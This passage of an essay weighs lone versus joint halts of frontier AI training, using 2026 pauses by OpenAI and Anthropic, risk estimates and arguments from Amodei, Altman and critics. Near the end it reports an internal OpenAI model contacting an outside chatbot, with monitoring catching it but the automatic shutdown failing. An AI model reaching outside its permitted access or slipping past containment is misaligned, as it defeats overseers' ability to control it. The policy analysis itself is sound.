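Halting alone is also expensive. OpenAI has acknowledged that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. Each week of delay leaves less time to earn that money back. A company that bears this loss alone has a strong reason to keep its halt short.

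In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Anthropic on its own held back an early version of Claude because it feared starting an arms race. Amodei later said that "probably the world gained a few months", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. The gain ended when another company released a chatbot. The hold did not prevent the race, and Amodei has said that it had a clear business cost.

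The formula covers only when a capability arrives, but a halt also stops the developer's own model from doing harm. Suppose each of three developers runs an independent 1% risk of catastrophe every month, which is the ceiling the AI Futures Project suggested. Over four months, the combined risk is 11.4%. If one developer stops, the risk falls to 7.7%, and if all three stop, it falls to zero. A lone halt therefore removes about a third of the risk, even if the developer is in third place.

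These figures cover only the four months of the halt. If a developer resumes with the same model and safeguards, its monthly risk will be the same as before, so the halt will have only postponed the danger.

OpenAI's August pause kept the company's riskiest training from causing another break-in like the one at Hugging Face while staff secured the systems, and no rival had to cooperate. Altman said at the time that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training, slows development pace amid safety concerns*.

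A lone halt may also set an example. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract staff and customers and their rivals copy them. Developers have copied one another's safety frameworks and promises to give evaluators access, but there is little evidence that they copy halts. Mowshowitz objects that racing in order to lead by example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, but this objection does not apply to a halt.

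There is less evidence that a halt prompts regulation. Amodei's first essay and a public debate about slowing down followed OpenAI's August pause, but by early December the United States had no law limiting the pace of AI. A halt also alerts rivals to a danger, so they can check their own models for it, as OpenAI's warning about Astra did.

### Arguments over stopping together

Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work without them losing their commercial position or the United States losing its lead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want companies to keep building smarter AI, and they value competition because it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. All three therefore want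 shared limits while developers continue to compete.

In an August letter, Senator Bernie Sanders told Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to halt AI development because they were losing control of the technology. If the main American companies all halted, the estimates above suggest that they would delay the frontier by four months to a year before Chinese developers caught up.

Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks made a similar argument in July, when he took the Chinese model Kimi K3's first place on a coding leaderboard as proof that the United States could not risk slowing AI development through excessive regulation. One leaderboard is weak evidence of a model's overall ability, but some people who favour a slowdown also worry about falling behind.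 Anthropic argued in May that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for it.

Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially since China would have to advance the frontier by itself. The AI Futures Project adds that China might slow down too, because it also wants AI development to be safe. Neither reply establishes how China would act. But a joint halt can include a rule that ends it early if an outsider comes close to catching up, so the participants risk only part of their lead.

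Others distrust the companies that would agree to a joint halt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. But he also considers the race a recipe for the worst outcomes, and thinks regulation can change companies' incentives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported similar suspicions in June, when Anthropic raised the idea of a pause within days of filing for its share listing. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said the big companies were joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI.

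This criticism applies more to a joint halt than to a lone one. In the example above, the leader falls to third place if it stops alone for four months but keeps its lead if its rivals stop too. Smaller developers outside the halt would gain ground, but any that had to join would stay where they were. An independent auditor or a regulator, rather than the leading companies, could set the terms, though this would not remove the leader's advantage.

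A longer delay also postpones more of AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If research depends on the newest models, a joint halt that delays the frontier by four months could delay such cures by four months too. Altman accepts that pacing has drawbacks but considers it worthwhile.

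A training pause would not delay all of AI's benefits, since people would keep the models they already have. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI never improves further, because most of the economy has barely started to use it.

The end of a joint halt could be more dangerous than the end of a lone one. Several developers would restart together and might rush, because each would have stored improvements and fear that the others had more. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to discourage such a rush after a long international agreement. A developer that halts alone may also rush, because it restarts behind its rivals.

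### What developers did with the time

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei lists four uses for extra time: running AI companies more carefully, aligning models with human values, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them more thoroughly. He dismissed the 2023 pause proposals because researchers need capable models for most of this work.

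The AI Futures Project thinks that a month gained by halting late, when AI is close to surpassing people, is worth more than a month gained by halting now. The danger is greater then, and the models can do more of the safety research. Developers can use up their lead over those that don't halt only once, so an early halt could leave less time for a later one. But an early halt could also improve security before there is anything much more dangerous to steal.

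The halts of 2026 give some mixed evidence on how well developers use the time. During its two-week pause in August, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. About a month later, the monitoring quickly caught an internal model contacting an outside chatbot, but the automatic shutdown failed, and this incident led to OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI could evidently detect misbehaviour by then, but its containment still had serious gaps.

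The number of security fixes Anthropic has reported is weak evidence of safety without information on how serious the flaws were and how many remain. According to Eadicicco, the company is setting up computing systems to protect its model weights. These systems are a more useful sign of progress than the number of fixes or of staff reassigned, because outsiders could test them.

It is also unclear how much of this work required a halt. A company can repair software while it trains a model, and Astra's better behaviour in tests may have come from training changes that OpenAI would have made anyway. Nobody has compared a developer that halted with a similar one that put the same effort into safety without stopping.

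No developers have halted jointly, so there is no record of whether rivals would use the time to share solutions. They would have less reason to hide safety methods from one another during the halt, when none could use them to gain a lead, but they would still compete after the restart.

Embedded evaluators could collect better evidence by running the same security and alignment tests before and after a halt. METR's team at Anthropic could do this before pretraining starts in January.
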